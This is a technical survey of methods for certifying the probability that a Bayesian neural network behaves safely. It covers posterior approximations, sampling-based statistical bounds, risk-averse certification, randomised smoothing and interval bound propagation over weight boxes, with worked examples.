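# Probabilistic safety certification of Bayesian neural networks

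## Bayesian neural networks and the probability of safe behaviour

Probabilistic safety certification is a group of methods for proving how likely a Bayesian neural network (BNN) is to behave safely. A BNN has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each weight. An ordinary network either gives an unsafe output somewhere in a given range of inputs or it doesn't. A BNN represents many networks, so its probability of safe behaviour is the share of the distribution made up of networks that never give an unsafe output on that range. A certification method computes a number and proves that the true probability is at least that large.

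Interest in the problem comes from safety-critical uses such as driving and medicine. Ordinary networks are often overconfident and prone to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the network gets them wrong. BNNs look attractive because they provide a measure of their own uncertainty, but this does not guarantee safe behaviour. In 2019 researchers began to estimate the probability of safe behaviour by sampling networks. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) gave the first certified lower bound on that probability.

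### From fixed weights to a posterior

A neural network works in layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies them by weights, adds constants called biases, and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function, the activation. In the notation of Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020), in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*, layer i computes

l_i = s_i(W_i · l_(i−1) + b_i),

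where W_i holds the weights, b_i the biases, and s_i is the activation. A very common activation is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Papers on certification usually count the biases among the weights and write w for the whole list and f_w for the network that has those weights.

Ordinary training looks for a single good value of w, typically the one that makes the training data most probable, and discards the rest. Many of the discarded values may fit the data nearly as well, and they can behave quite differently on inputs unlike those in the training set.

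Bayesian training keeps them. It starts from a prior, p(w), a distribution over weights that someone chooses before looking at any data (often a normal distribution centred on zero for each weight). The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability of the observed data D if w were the right setting. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / ∫ p(D | w′) p(w′) dw′.

Suppose there were only two candidate networks, A and B, equally probable beforehand, and that the data were four times as probable under A as under B. The posterior would then give A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. A real posterior weights a continuum of networks in the same way, and its spread reflects the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data.

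To use a BNN, one draws several weight vectors from the posterior and runs the input through each of the resulting networks. Similar outputs indicate low uncertainty. The BNN's final answer is the average of the outputs, and bounding this averaged decision became a separate research problem between 2021 and 2023.

### Two approximations

The integral in the denominator covers every possible setting of the weights and has no closed form for a neural network, so practitioners use an approximate posterior. The certification literature mostly relies on one of two kinds.

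Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and searches it for the member closest to the true posterior. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, made this practical with an algorithm they named Bayes by Backprop. Each weight gets its own normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, independent of all the others. This is the mean-field Gaussian posterior. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations so as to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution q lies from another. The unknown integral enters that divergence only as a constant, which leaves a cost that a computer can estimate:

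KL[q(w) ‖ p(w)] − E_q[log p(D | w)].

The first term penalises departure from the prior and the second rewards fitting the data. At each step the algorithm draws standard normal noise ε, sets w = μ + σ · ε, and updates μ and σ using ordinary gradients. This only doubles the number of parameters, since each weight now has a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single value.

For certification the independence matters more than the speed. Consider a weight box, a set of weights that allows each weight j an interval from l_j to u_j. Under a mean-field Gaussian posterior the probability of the whole box is simply a product, with one factor per weight:

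Φ((u_j − μ_j)/σ_j) − Φ((l_j − μ_j)/σ_j),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. With correlated weights the same calculation would be a hard integral in as many dimensions as the network has weights.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) assumes no such shape. Neal (2011), who first applied this technique from physics to neural networks, explains it in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* with a frictionless puck sliding over a landscape. The puck's position is the current weight vector, and the height of the ground is minus the logarithm of the posterior density, so probable weights lie in the valleys. The algorithm gives the puck a random push, simulates its path for a while, and proposes its end point as the next sample. An accept-or-reject step then corrects for errors in the simulation. Only differences in height affect the motion, so here too the intractable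 integral cancels. If the procedure runs long enough, its samples follow the true posterior.

HMC returns a list of weight vectors, with no formula for the density between them. In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) treat that list as the posterior. They check each sampled network separately, as a fixed network, and count the safe ones towards the certified probability. If 700 of 720 equally weighted samples passed, the certified probability for that list would be 700/720, or about 0.97.

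### The specification and P_safe

Proving that a network is safe requires a precise specification of safety. A specification is a pair (T, S), where T is a region of inputs and S is a set of acceptable outputs. A network meets the specification if every input in T leads to an output in S. Wicker and colleagues describe S by linear constraints on the network's final layer, C·y + d ≥ 0, where y is the output vector, C is a matrix and d is a vector.

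Their introductory example is a BNN that learns the curve y = x³ from 50 noisy points. T is the interval from −0.2 to 0.2, and S is the interval from −5 to 5, which takes two constraints, y + 5 ≥ 0 and 5 − y ≥ 0. For an image classifier, T might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. S then contains the outputs in which the correct class scores at least as high as every other class, which takes one linear constraint for each other class. A network that meets this specification has no adversarial examples in T.

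Probabilistic safety is the posterior probability of drawing a network that meets the specification:

P_safe(T, S) = Prob( f_w(x) ∈ S for every x ∈ T ), with w drawn from the posterior.

(Some later papers, including the 2023 one, use the name probabilistic robustness for the same quantity.)

The condition "for every x ∈ T" is inside the probability, so P_safe is the probability that a single network drawn from the posterior is safe on all of T. This can be much lower than the probability of safety at any one input. Suppose ten networks each have posterior probability 0.1, T contains ten inputs, and each network fails on exactly one input, different for each network. At every input, nine of the ten networks are safe, so the pointwise probability of safety is 0.9. But P_safe is zero, because every network fails on some input in T.

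Wicker and colleagues show that P_safe is at most the smallest pointwise probability over T, because a network that is safe on all of T is also safe at the worst single input. The pointwise probability is the right measure if the input is fixed before the network is sampled. P_safe also covers an attacker who knows which network was sampled and chooses the input accordingly.

A P_safe of 0.95 means that 95% of the posterior probability is on networks that have no failures in T. It does not mean that 95% of inputs are handled safely or that the system will fail one time in twenty, because the definition assumes no distribution over inputs. A network that fails at a single point of T counts against P_safe as much as one that fails on all of T.

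Certification rests on restating this in terms of weights. Let H be the set of all weight vectors whose networks meet the specification:

H = { w : f_w(x) ∈ S for every x ∈ T }.

This is the largest safe weight set. Drawing a network from a BNN just means drawing a weight vector, and the network is safe exactly when that vector lies in H. So P_safe is the posterior mass of H:

P_safe(T, S) = ∫_H p(w | D) dw.

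This follows trivially from the definition, as Wicker and colleagues note, but it is useful in practice. Any subset of H, however crudely chosen, has no more probability mass than H itself. Finding a set of provably safe weights and computing its probability therefore gives a certified lower bound on P_safe.

### Why exact computation is out of reach

Bounds are needed because computing P_safe exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. Even a single fixed network is hard to check. Searching for a violation of a specification is a case of deciding whether a network has any input that satisfies one set of linear constraints while its output satisfies another. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, repairing gaps in a 2017 proof. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no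 known method of finding one stays fast as the problem grows.

The difficulty comes from the number of possible ReLU states. Each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, so n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. For any fixed combination, the network is a linear function, and linear programming solves the problem quickly. Sälzer and Lange also show that restricting the architecture hardly helps, since the problem is already hard with one hidden layer and one output.

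Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) point out in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* that deciding whether a single BNN weight vector belongs to the safe set H takes as much computation as verifying a deterministic network. Computing P_safe requires deciding this for a continuum of weight vectors, then integrating over H in perhaps a million dimensions. H need not be convex and can consist of separate pieces.

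### A network with two weights

With only two weights the whole calculation fits on a page. Batten and colleagues illustrate their method with the network

f(x) = ReLU(w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x)),

which has no biases and whose two weights are independent standard normal variables. Their example has the single input 1 and treats outputs of at most 1 as safe. Let T be the whole interval [0, 1] instead.

If w₁ is zero or negative, the inner ReLU and the network both output 0 for every x in T. If w₁ is positive and w₂ is zero or negative, the outer ReLU outputs 0. If both weights are positive, the output is w₁w₂x, which is largest at x = 1, where it equals w₁w₂. The network is therefore unsafe exactly when both weights are positive and their product exceeds 1, so widening T has not changed the safe set.

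The probability of that event is an integral in one variable,

∫ φ(a) · [1 − Φ(1/a)] da over all a > 0,

where φ is the standard normal density. It comes to about 0.052, so P_safe is about 0.948. In this network the smallest pointwise probability is also 0.948, because every unsafe network fails at x = 1. At x = 0.5 the output is safe with probability 0.985, since there the product of the weights would have to exceed 2.

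Now suppose that nobody could do the integral and that weight boxes were the only tool. Five of them already cover most of the safe set:

| Weight box | Why every network in it is safe | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ ≤ 0, any w₂ | the inner ReLU outputs 0 | 0.500 |
| w₁ > 0, w₂ ≤ 0 | the outer ReLU outputs 0 | 0.250 |
| w₁ in [0, 1], w₂ in [0, 1] | the product is at most 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.117 |
| w₁ in [0, 0.5], w₂ in [1, 2] | the product is at most 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.026 |
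| w₁ in [1, 2], w₂ in [0, 0.5] | the product is at most 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 0.026 |
| Total | | 0.919 |

Each probability is a product of two one-dimensional ones. A standard normal variable falls between 0 and 0.5 with probability 0.191 and between 1 and 2 with probability 0.136, so the box with those sides has probability 0.191 × 0.136, or 0.026. The boxes touch only along their edges, which have probability zero. If two of them overlapped, the sum would count some networks twice and might no longer be a valid lower bound.

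The total, 0.919, is a certified lower bound on P_safe, with no chance of error. No box covers the remaining 0.081 of the mass, of which about 0.029 is safe. More boxes would recover some of that safe mass. Adding [0.5, 2/3] × [1, 1.5] and its mirror image raises the bound to 0.929. The gains shrink because the border of the safe set is the curve w₁w₂ = 1, which straight-edged boxes can only approach in ever smaller steps. Using bigger boxes doesn't solve this. The square [0, 2] × [0, 2] contains many safe networks but contributes nothing to the bound because it also contains unsafe ones.

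Here the safe boxes are obvious. For a real network, an algorithm has to prove that every network in a box is safe on every input in T. The 2020 method does this with bound propagation, which carries intervals through the network layer by layer.

### Which posterior the guarantee covers

These guarantees apply only to the distribution used in the calculation. In a remark on notation, Wicker and colleagues explain that their symbol for the posterior denotes whatever distribution variational inference or HMC has produced. The proof does not establish how close that distribution is to the true posterior.

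Suppose that the standard normals in the two-weight network came from variational inference and that the true posterior was wider, with a standard deviation of 1.5 for each weight. The true probability of safety would then be about 0.889. The certified 0.919 would still be correct for the approximate posterior but too high for the true one.

Approximate inference could realistically overestimate P_safe. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025), a comparison of methods for Bayesian regression, reports that mean-field variational inference tends to produce distributions that are too narrow and miss correlations between parameters. *When to Trust AI* (2023), a survey of neural network certification, also warns that standard Bayesian inference for BNNs tends to underestimate uncertainty. If the networks near the centre of the posterior are safe and those further out are not, which often seems likely,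 too narrow a posterior will make the estimate of P_safe too high. In other cases, the estimate could be too low.

The best evidence of how far off the approximations are for networks of realistic size comes from *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021), which used HMC as a reference. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the researchers ran HMC on 512 of Google's TPU chips. They collected 720 samples, using as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. They compared the resulting predictions with those of methods that need less computation. Mean-field variational inference predicted the same class as HMC on 88.8% of test images. Deep ensembles, which are collections of separately trained ordinary networks, agreed with HMC on 91.5%, and one HMC run agreed with the others on 94.0%.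 The mean-field posterior was the poorest match of all the Bayesian approximations and ensembles in the comparison.

Farquhar, Smith and Gal, in *Liberty or Depth* (2020), found that the mean-field assumption becomes less restrictive as networks get deeper, and noted that the evidence against it came mostly from shallow networks. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) proves that, under mild assumptions, deep and wide enough networks have approximate posteriors whose predictions come arbitrarily close to those of the true posteriors. However, training may not find these approximations. Certification is easiest for mean-field posteriors, but the 2022 work acknowledges that practitioners rarely use mean-field variational inference because the results are poor.

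Switching to HMC helps only partly. Izmailov and colleagues point out that nobody can be sure an HMC run has converged, because it may have missed a region that holds most of the probability. Their own runs gave closely matching predictions but clearly sampled some individual weights from different distributions. HMC also takes a lot of computation. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) introduces a sampler up to ten times faster than a leading variant of HMC, but still describes sampling as considerably slower than non-Bayesian methods, even for small networks. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, call HMC on the full dataset the gold standard but impractical for large datasets, and are developing samplers that use only small batches of data at a time. Sampling also yields no closed-form posterior, as *Uncertainty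 quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes, so the simple product formula for the mass of a box no longer applies.

Even a perfect posterior depends on the prior, the likelihood and the training data, and these may not match the world. When Izmailov and colleagues tested their networks on photographs corrupted by noise, blur and similar effects, HMC did worst of all the methods they compared. Its accuracy was 70.9%, against 75.4% for mean-field variational inference and 77.0% for deep ensembles, although HMC was the most accurate of the three on clean images.

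## 2019: estimating the probability by sampling networks

*Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019) introduced the earliest method for quantifying the safety of a BNN. The method draws networks from the posterior one at a time and checks each on the whole input region, rather than searching for safe weights. A sampled network has fixed weights, so existing tools for ordinary networks can check it. Each network passes or fails, and the share of passes estimates the probability that a newly drawn network would pass. The result is a statistical bound, which has a small, chosen probability of being wrong.

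### Two measures of robustness

Cardelli and colleagues start from a test input x* and a bounded set T, typically a small region around x*. They define two probabilities of failure, so low values are good. One concerns how far the output moves:

p₁ = Prob( |σ(f_w(x*)) − σ(f_w(x))| > δ for some x ∈ T ).

Here σ is the softmax function, which turns a classifier's raw outputs into class probabilities, and δ is the largest acceptable change. 1 − p₁ resembles P_safe, but P_safe uses a fixed safe set S, whereas here the acceptable outputs are those around the sampled network's own output at x*. A network that is confidently wrong at x*, and equally wrong everywhere else in T, therefore counts as robust.

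The other probability concerns the class label:

p₂ = Prob( m(x) ≠ m(x*) for some x ∈ T ),

where m(x) is a label drawn at random according to the network's class probabilities. This brings in noise in the labels as well as uncertainty about the weights. If a network gives two classes nearly equal probability all over T, the drawn labels will often disagree, so p₂ will be high. But p₁ will be low, because the output hardly moves.

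### How many networks are enough

A standard result, the Chernoff bound (also named after Hoeffding or Okamoto), fixes the number of samples in advance. Let θ be the acceptable error and γ the acceptable probability of missing by more than that. Then

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

independent samples are enough. For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, this is ln(40)/0.005, or 738 networks. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, because a network with ten million weights still yields a single pass or fail. Precision costs far more than confidence:

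| Error θ | Probability of a larger error γ | Networks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 0.075 | 292 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 738 |
| 0.05 | 0.000001 | 2,902 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 18,445 |

Cardelli and colleagues used the settings in the top row. Since each sample meant solving a verification problem, they wanted to stop earlier where possible. A coin that nearly always lands the same way takes fewer tosses to measure, and a bound due to Pascal Massart exploits this. Unfortunately it depends on the very probability that one is trying to estimate. Jegourel, Sun and Dong (2018), in *On the sequential massart algorithm for statistical model checking*, provided the scheme that Cardelli and colleagues adapted, which uses a confidence interval [a, b] for the unknown probability instead. If the interval lies above one half, the requirement is

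n > 2/(9θ²) · ln(2/(γ − α)) · (3(1 − a) + θ)(3a + θ),

where α is the part of γ set aside for the chance that the interval itself is wrong. There is a mirror-image formula for intervals below one half.

After drawing each network, the algorithm updates the estimate and the interval, recomputes the required number of networks from both bounds, and takes the smaller. It stops when it has drawn that many. With α = 0.05, Massart's bound requires at most 181 networks if the interval lies above 0.9, and at most 171 if it lies below 0.1. For probabilities between about 0.23 and 0.79, the fixed 292 is the smaller number. If every network gave the same result and the interval were computed by the exact method described below, the algorithm would stop after fewer than 100 networks.

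Checking so often is a problem because recomputing an ordinary confidence interval after each sample, and stopping once it is narrow enough, does not guarantee the stated confidence. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, which examines software that estimates probabilities from simulations. A run of unrepresentative samples can shift the estimate and narrow the interval at the same time, so the procedure tends to stop before later samples correct the error. Of ten tools that stopped at a requested precision, only two used a sound method by default. Budde and colleagues do not discuss the BNN algorithm, but it also repeatedly checks an interval that is valid only for a single check, so its nominal 92.5% confidence is probably not strictly guaranteed.

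This is easy to repair by drawing the full Chernoff number of networks, or by using part of γ for a rough interval, computing the required number once from it, and then drawing that many. A newer option is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with high probability, however often one checks. *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?* (Denoodt and Hess, 2026) uses confidence sequences to decide how many networks to average for a prediction. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the method needed an average of 48.6 networks per image to match a 1,000-network reference on 99.8% of images, compared with 136 when the number was fixed. The method concerns the averaged prediction at one input, not P_safe, but the same intervals would work for a series of passes and fails.

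Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact calculation for yes-or-no data, over the Chernoff bound. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, it needs at most 9,701 samples, about half as many as the Chernoff bound. The interval is especially narrow when nearly every network passes. Suppose 1,000 sampled networks all pass. If P_safe were below 0.997, the chance of this would be less than 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or just under 0.05. So P_safe is at least 0.997 at 95% confidence.

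The two-weight network from the previous section has a true P_safe of about 0.948, so about 700 of 738 draws would be safe. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval would then run from 0.930 to 0.963. Its lower end is closer to the true value than the guaranteed lower bound of 0.919 from the five weight boxes, but the interval could miss the true value.

All these formulas assume independent draws, which take very little computation to get from a mean-field posterior. Successive HMC samples are correlated, so the guarantee strictly holds only if we treat the stored list of networks as the posterior and draw from it at random.

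### Verifiers and attacks

The statistics guarantee only that the observed pass rate is close to the true pass rate of the test the researchers ran. If the test is a sound verifier, a pass proves that the network has no violation anywhere in T. If the test is an attack, it searches for a violation, typically by following the network's gradient towards inputs that the network classifies less confidently. Finding a violation proves the network unsafe, but the network may still be unsafe if the attack fails, because a better attack might have succeeded.

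If P_safe is 0.80 and an attack misses a quarter of the unsafe networks, the pass rate will converge to 0.85 instead of 0.80 as the sample grows. A thousand failed attacks therefore do not show that P_safe is at least 0.997. A sound verifier that sometimes fails to prove a safe network safe makes the pass rate too low, which still leaves a valid lower bound.

Cardelli and colleagues used both kinds of test. Their verifier, which Wenjie Ruan and colleagues had published in 2018, finds the inputs in T that make a network's output smallest and largest. It scaled poorly, so they applied it to the easy problem of telling ones from sevens in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a network with one layer of 512 hidden neurons. Even then, they varied only the pixels in a small marked feature of each image. For the full set of digits, and for a two-class set of German traffic signs, they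 attacked each sampled network separately with gradient attacks. Those results measure resistance to particular attacks and may overstate safety.

### Digits and traffic signs

The experiments compared approximate posteriors from HMC, variational inference, and Monte Carlo dropout. Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off parts of a network each time the network runs and treats the resulting variation as a posterior.

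On the ones and sevens, the sound verifier gave very different results for HMC, variational inference and dropout. With HMC, the probability of robustness fell smoothly as the input region grew or the acceptable change in output shrank. With variational inference it also fell smoothly, but less markedly. With dropout it dropped abruptly from 1 to 0, as though nearly all the sampled networks were the same. The three methods had similar accuracy, so ordinary testing would not have revealed these differences. Cardelli and colleagues suggest that dropout underestimates uncertainty under attack. Their published maps cover only two images, however, so they illustrate the differences but don't establish how general they are.

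Cardelli and colleagues ran the attacks on the full set of digits using 50 test images, at an average of 120 seconds per image. Dropout consistently withstood weak attacks, but HMC held up relatively better against strong ones. The traffic-sign network had about 4.3 million weights and included convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters. It was much less robust than the digit networks under all three methods. HMC kept some robustness and gave the best safety figures, though it was sometimes less accurate than the other two. The researchers propose using such figures to choose between models, giving up some accuracy for robustness where mistakes have serious consequences.

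### Simulated driving

Later that year, largely the same group of researchers applied the idea to self-driving cars. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) trained BNNs to steer a car directly from camera images in the CARLA driving simulator. They used the fixed Chernoff number of samples, which lets all the simulations run in parallel.

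They estimated two probabilities. One is the probability that a drive stays within safe boundaries for a given time. This differs from P_safe because the controller is not random. The car takes the most probable steering angle at each camera image, and the probability is over simulated drives with varying conditions. The guarantee therefore covers the simulated conditions in the proportions in which the researchers sampled them, so an unsafe situation that is rare in the simulator hardly affects it.

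In one test the car entered a roundabout and took the first exit. The training data came only from clear weather at noon, while the test included other weather. The estimated probabilities of a safe drive, each with an error margin of 0.05, were 0.91 for variational inference, 0.766 for HMC and 0.58 for dropout. Dropout had a perfect score in the training weather and 0.87 with rain excluded, but it failed badly in rain. HMC was the most robust method on the traffic signs but came second here because its behaviour varied widely and more drives crossed the boundary. The ranking of posteriors can therefore depend on the measure of safety.

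The other probability is decision confidence, the posterior probability that a sampled network steers within a small distance of the chosen angle. It is useful when a BNN gives equal probability to swerving left and right around an obstacle. Averaging the two angles would send the car straight into the obstacle, but low confidence shows that the sampled networks disagree. Michelmore and colleagues made the car slow down and alert the driver when confidence fell below 0.7, and brake and hand over control below 0.6. They also slowed it when mutual information, another measure of uncertainty, was high. In unfamiliar conditions this raised the estimated probability of avoiding a collision from 0.00 to 0.90. In familiar conditions the car remained safe and never signalled the driver to take over.

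### Is a small chance of error acceptable?

Researchers who want certified bounds object to any chance of error in safety-critical use. A developer who certifies a thousand inputs this way at 95% confidence could end up with fifty false certificates and no way of telling which they are.

Defenders of sampling can answer that higher confidence requires relatively little extra sampling. The sample size grows only with the logarithm of 1/γ, so cutting the chance of error from one in twenty to one in a million raises the number of networks from 738 to 2,902. To have 95% confidence that all thousand certificates are correct, the developer needs 2,120 networks per input.

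They can also point out that the posterior is itself approximate. A one-in-a-million chance of sampling error seems unimportant next to the mismatch that Izmailov and colleagues found between mean-field variational inference and HMC. But this argument is weaker if the deployed system draws its weights from the approximate posterior, because its behaviour then depends on that distribution, for which a certified bound holds exactly.

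Computation matters more than the chance of error, but neither sampling nor certified methods clearly need less of it. Sampling requires a separate verification for each network, while one proof about a weight box covers infinitely many. If each verification took ten minutes, 738 of them would take about five days on one machine. But certified methods have to search the space of weights for safe regions, which sampling does not. Batten and colleagues give this search as the reason BNNs are so much harder to verify than ordinary networks.

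Sampling is also a poor way to establish probabilities extremely close to 1. To show that P_safe is at least 0.999999 at 95% confidence, about three million sampled networks would all have to pass. A single proof would be enough if a safe box holding at least that much of the posterior mass could be found. For lower targets, the small chance of error seems a weak reason to reject sampling, provided that the verifier is sound.

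### Averaging over the worst cases

More recent work has used sampling to study how badly a BNN fails, as well as how often. *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces RAC-BNN, a tool that estimates the average over the worst part of the output distribution. This average, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), comes from finance and is one of the coherent distortion risk measures, which give extra weight to bad outcomes. At risk level 0.25, CVaR is the mean of the worst quarter of cases, and at level 1 it is the ordinary mean.

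RAC-BNN samples inputs as well as weights and runs the networks to collect outputs. It first encloses these in a template polytope, a shape whose faces point in directions chosen beforehand. Optimisation then means pushing each face inwards until it touches the outermost sample. For n output dimensions and L faces, the polytope misses at most a share ε of the output distribution, with probability at least 1 − β, if the number of samples is at least

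(1/ε) · e/(e − 1) · (ln(1/β) + n + L).

With two outputs, 16 faces, ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, this comes to 665 samples. In the conference version, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the approximation "probabilistically sound", a more careful claim than "sound" in the 2024 abstract.

The tool then computes the CVaR of the sampled outputs and bounds its distance from the true value. For image classifiers the score is the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the right one. It runs from −1 for a confident correct answer to 1 for a confident mistake. Zhang and colleagues tested a BNN on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with these results (each within 0.1 of the true value):

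| Change to the image | Mean of all cases | Worst half | Worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in every pixel | −0.191 | 0.443 | 0.885 |
| Rotation by up to 15° | −0.119 | 0.525 | 0.964 |
| Change of contrast | −0.152 | 0.562 | 0.849 |

The network looks robust on average but makes confident mistakes in the worst quarter of cases. A BNN for handwritten digits, by contrast, stayed at −0.986 or below even in its worst quarter. Estimates further into the tail need many more samples. For the digits, at 95% confidence and an error of 0.1, the mean takes 2,520 samples and the worst quarter takes 38,844.

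Zhang and colleagues compared their tool with *BNN-DP* (Adams, Patane and colleagues, 2023), a certified method for bounding a BNN's predictions. On the digits, BNN-DP gave an interval of width 1.572 in 25 seconds, while RAC-BNN gave one of width 0.1 in about 4 seconds. These widths are not directly comparable, because BNN-DP's interval covers every input in the region, including the worst one, while RAC-BNN's covers an average over randomly sampled inputs and has a width the user chooses in advance. Cardelli and colleagues had already warned against assuming a distribution over inputs in safety-critical work, because adversarial examples often occupy a negligible part of the input space. Random sampling would almost certainly miss them, even with a risk level of 0.25.

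The guarantee may also not hold, because it requires independent outputs. The notation in the 2024 version suggests that the tool combines each sampled input with each sampled weight vector. Outputs that share an input or a weight vector are not independent, so the stated numbers of samples would be too small if the tool does this. Drawing a new input and a new weight vector for each output would solve the problem.

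### Smoothing a random predictor

Randomised smoothing covers every input within a given distance without verifying any individual network. It adds random noise to the input many times and averages the predictions. A small shift in the original input changes the distribution of noisy inputs only a little, which limits how much the averaged output can change. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the output falls in a certain region with probability p, that probability is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) after any shift of the input by at most r. For example, if p is 0.95 and r is half of σ, the probability remains at least 0.87.

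Averaging can do harm when the predictions include two distinct possibilities, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) therefore group the noisy predictions into clusters, discard outliers and average within each cluster. They then select one cluster at random, with larger clusters more likely to be chosen. They estimate the probabilities used in the formula from a fresh sample, using Clopper–Pearson intervals. This gives a lower bound on the probability that the smoothed output lands in one of several boxes, for every input within distance r.

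Their definition of a stochastic predictor includes BNNs, but they did not test one. One experiment used a different kind of generative network to predict traffic, and the other used a quadrotor controller that chooses at random between possible actions. In one set of 100 simulated flights, the quadrotor crashed 10 times with clustered smoothing, 36 times with no smoothing and 41 times with an earlier smoothing method. The guarantee covers the controller's output at each step, not the whole flight.

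For a BNN, such a certificate would apply to the smoothed predictor, which behaves differently from the original. It would not bound P_safe, because it doesn't establish what share of the posterior consists of networks that are safe on all of T. Figueiredo and colleagues advise against the method where the output must match the original predictor's.

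## 2020: the first certified lower bound

Sampling networks one at a time always leaves a small chance of a wrong answer. In 2020 Wicker and colleagues removed this chance by checking whole boxes of weights and adding up the posterior mass of the boxes they could prove safe. The method is correct, but Batten and colleagues later found that the released code overstates P_safe, so the probabilities published in 2020 are unreliable.

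### The algorithm

The algorithm takes a BNN with a mean-field Gaussian posterior, a specification (T, S), a number of draws N and a weight margin γ. It repeats four steps N times:

1. Draw a weight vector w′ from the posterior.
2. Build a box around it by giving each weight j the interval from w′_j − γσ_j to w′_j + γσ_j, where σ_j is that weight's posterior standard deviation.
3. Propagate T and the box through the network together. This gives a range that contains every output of every network in the box, for every input in T.
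4. Keep the box if the whole range lies in S, and discard it otherwise.

Finally, the algorithm deals with any overlaps between the kept boxes and adds up their posterior mass. (The printed pseudocode multiplies γ by the variance of each weight. The released code uses the standard deviation, and Batten and colleagues describe the method that way too.)

The two-weight network from the first section, f(x) = ReLU(w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x)), makes a convenient test. Both weights are standard normal, T is [0, 1], and outputs of at most 1 are safe. With a margin of 0.5, three draws might go like this:

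| Draw (w₁, w₂) | Weight box | Outputs on T | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 1.0) | [−0.4, 0.6] × [0.5, 1.5] | 0 to 0.9 | kept | 0.092 |
| (1.0, 0.1) | [0.5, 1.5] × [−0.4, 0.6] | 0 to 0.9 | kept | 0.092 |
| (1.1, 0.9) | [0.6, 1.6] × [0.4, 1.4] | 0 to 2.24 | discarded | – |

The two kept boxes overlap slightly and together hold 0.183 of the posterior mass, so three draws are enough to prove that P_safe is at least 0.183. The true value is about 0.948, and more draws would bring the bound closer to it.

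The third draw is a safe network, because 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99, but its box also contains unsafe networks, so none of the box counts. A margin of 0.004 would have made this box safe, but then each of the three boxes would have held less than a hundred-thousandth of the mass. Choosing γ always involves this trade-off, because wider boxes hold more mass but are more likely to fail the check.

### Why any choice of boxes gives a valid bound

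Every kept box lies inside H, the set of all safe weight vectors, because step 3 never leaves out a possible output. The kept boxes together therefore have at most the probability mass of H, which is P_safe. This proof works for any choice of boxes.

The random draws only determine which boxes the algorithm tries. An unlucky run may find no safe box and return zero, a true but useless lower bound. In the 2019 method, by contrast, an unlucky sample can produce a false statement about the BNN.

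This also lets the user try ten different margins and report the highest bound, pool the safe boxes from all ten runs, or place boxes by hand, for example around the posterior mean. The bound remains valid in each case, whereas rerunning a sampling-based statistical test until it gives a good result invalidates its stated confidence.

A low bound is not evidence that the BNN is unsafe. A box may fail because it contains an unsafe network or because step 3 overestimated the range of outputs. The algorithm can't distinguish the two cases. Showing that P_safe is low requires an upper bound, which the same group added later.

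### Interval bound propagation with uncertain weights

Step 3 has to establish that

C · f_w(x) + d ≥ 0 for every x in T and every w in the box,

where C and d describe the safe set S. Researchers already had fast ways of doing this for ordinary networks, which multiply an uncertain value by a known weight. In a box of weights the weight is uncertain as well, so each layer multiplies two unknowns.

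Interval bound propagation (IBP) handles this with a rule about corners. Suppose a weight W lies in [W^L, W^U] and the neuron value z that it multiplies lies in [z^L, z^U]. For a fixed z, the product Wz changes linearly with W, so its extremes occur at the ends of the weight's interval. The same holds with the roles reversed. The smallest and largest products must therefore be among the four corner values:

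W^L z^L, W^L z^U, W^U z^L, W^U z^U.

The algorithm computes the lower bound on a neuron's total input by adding the smallest corner value of each incoming connection and the lower end of the bias. The largest corner values and the upper end of the bias give the upper bound. Common activation functions never decrease, so applying the function to both bounds gives the interval for the neuron's output. These output intervals are the inputs to the next layer. If T is not a box, the algorithm first encloses it in one.

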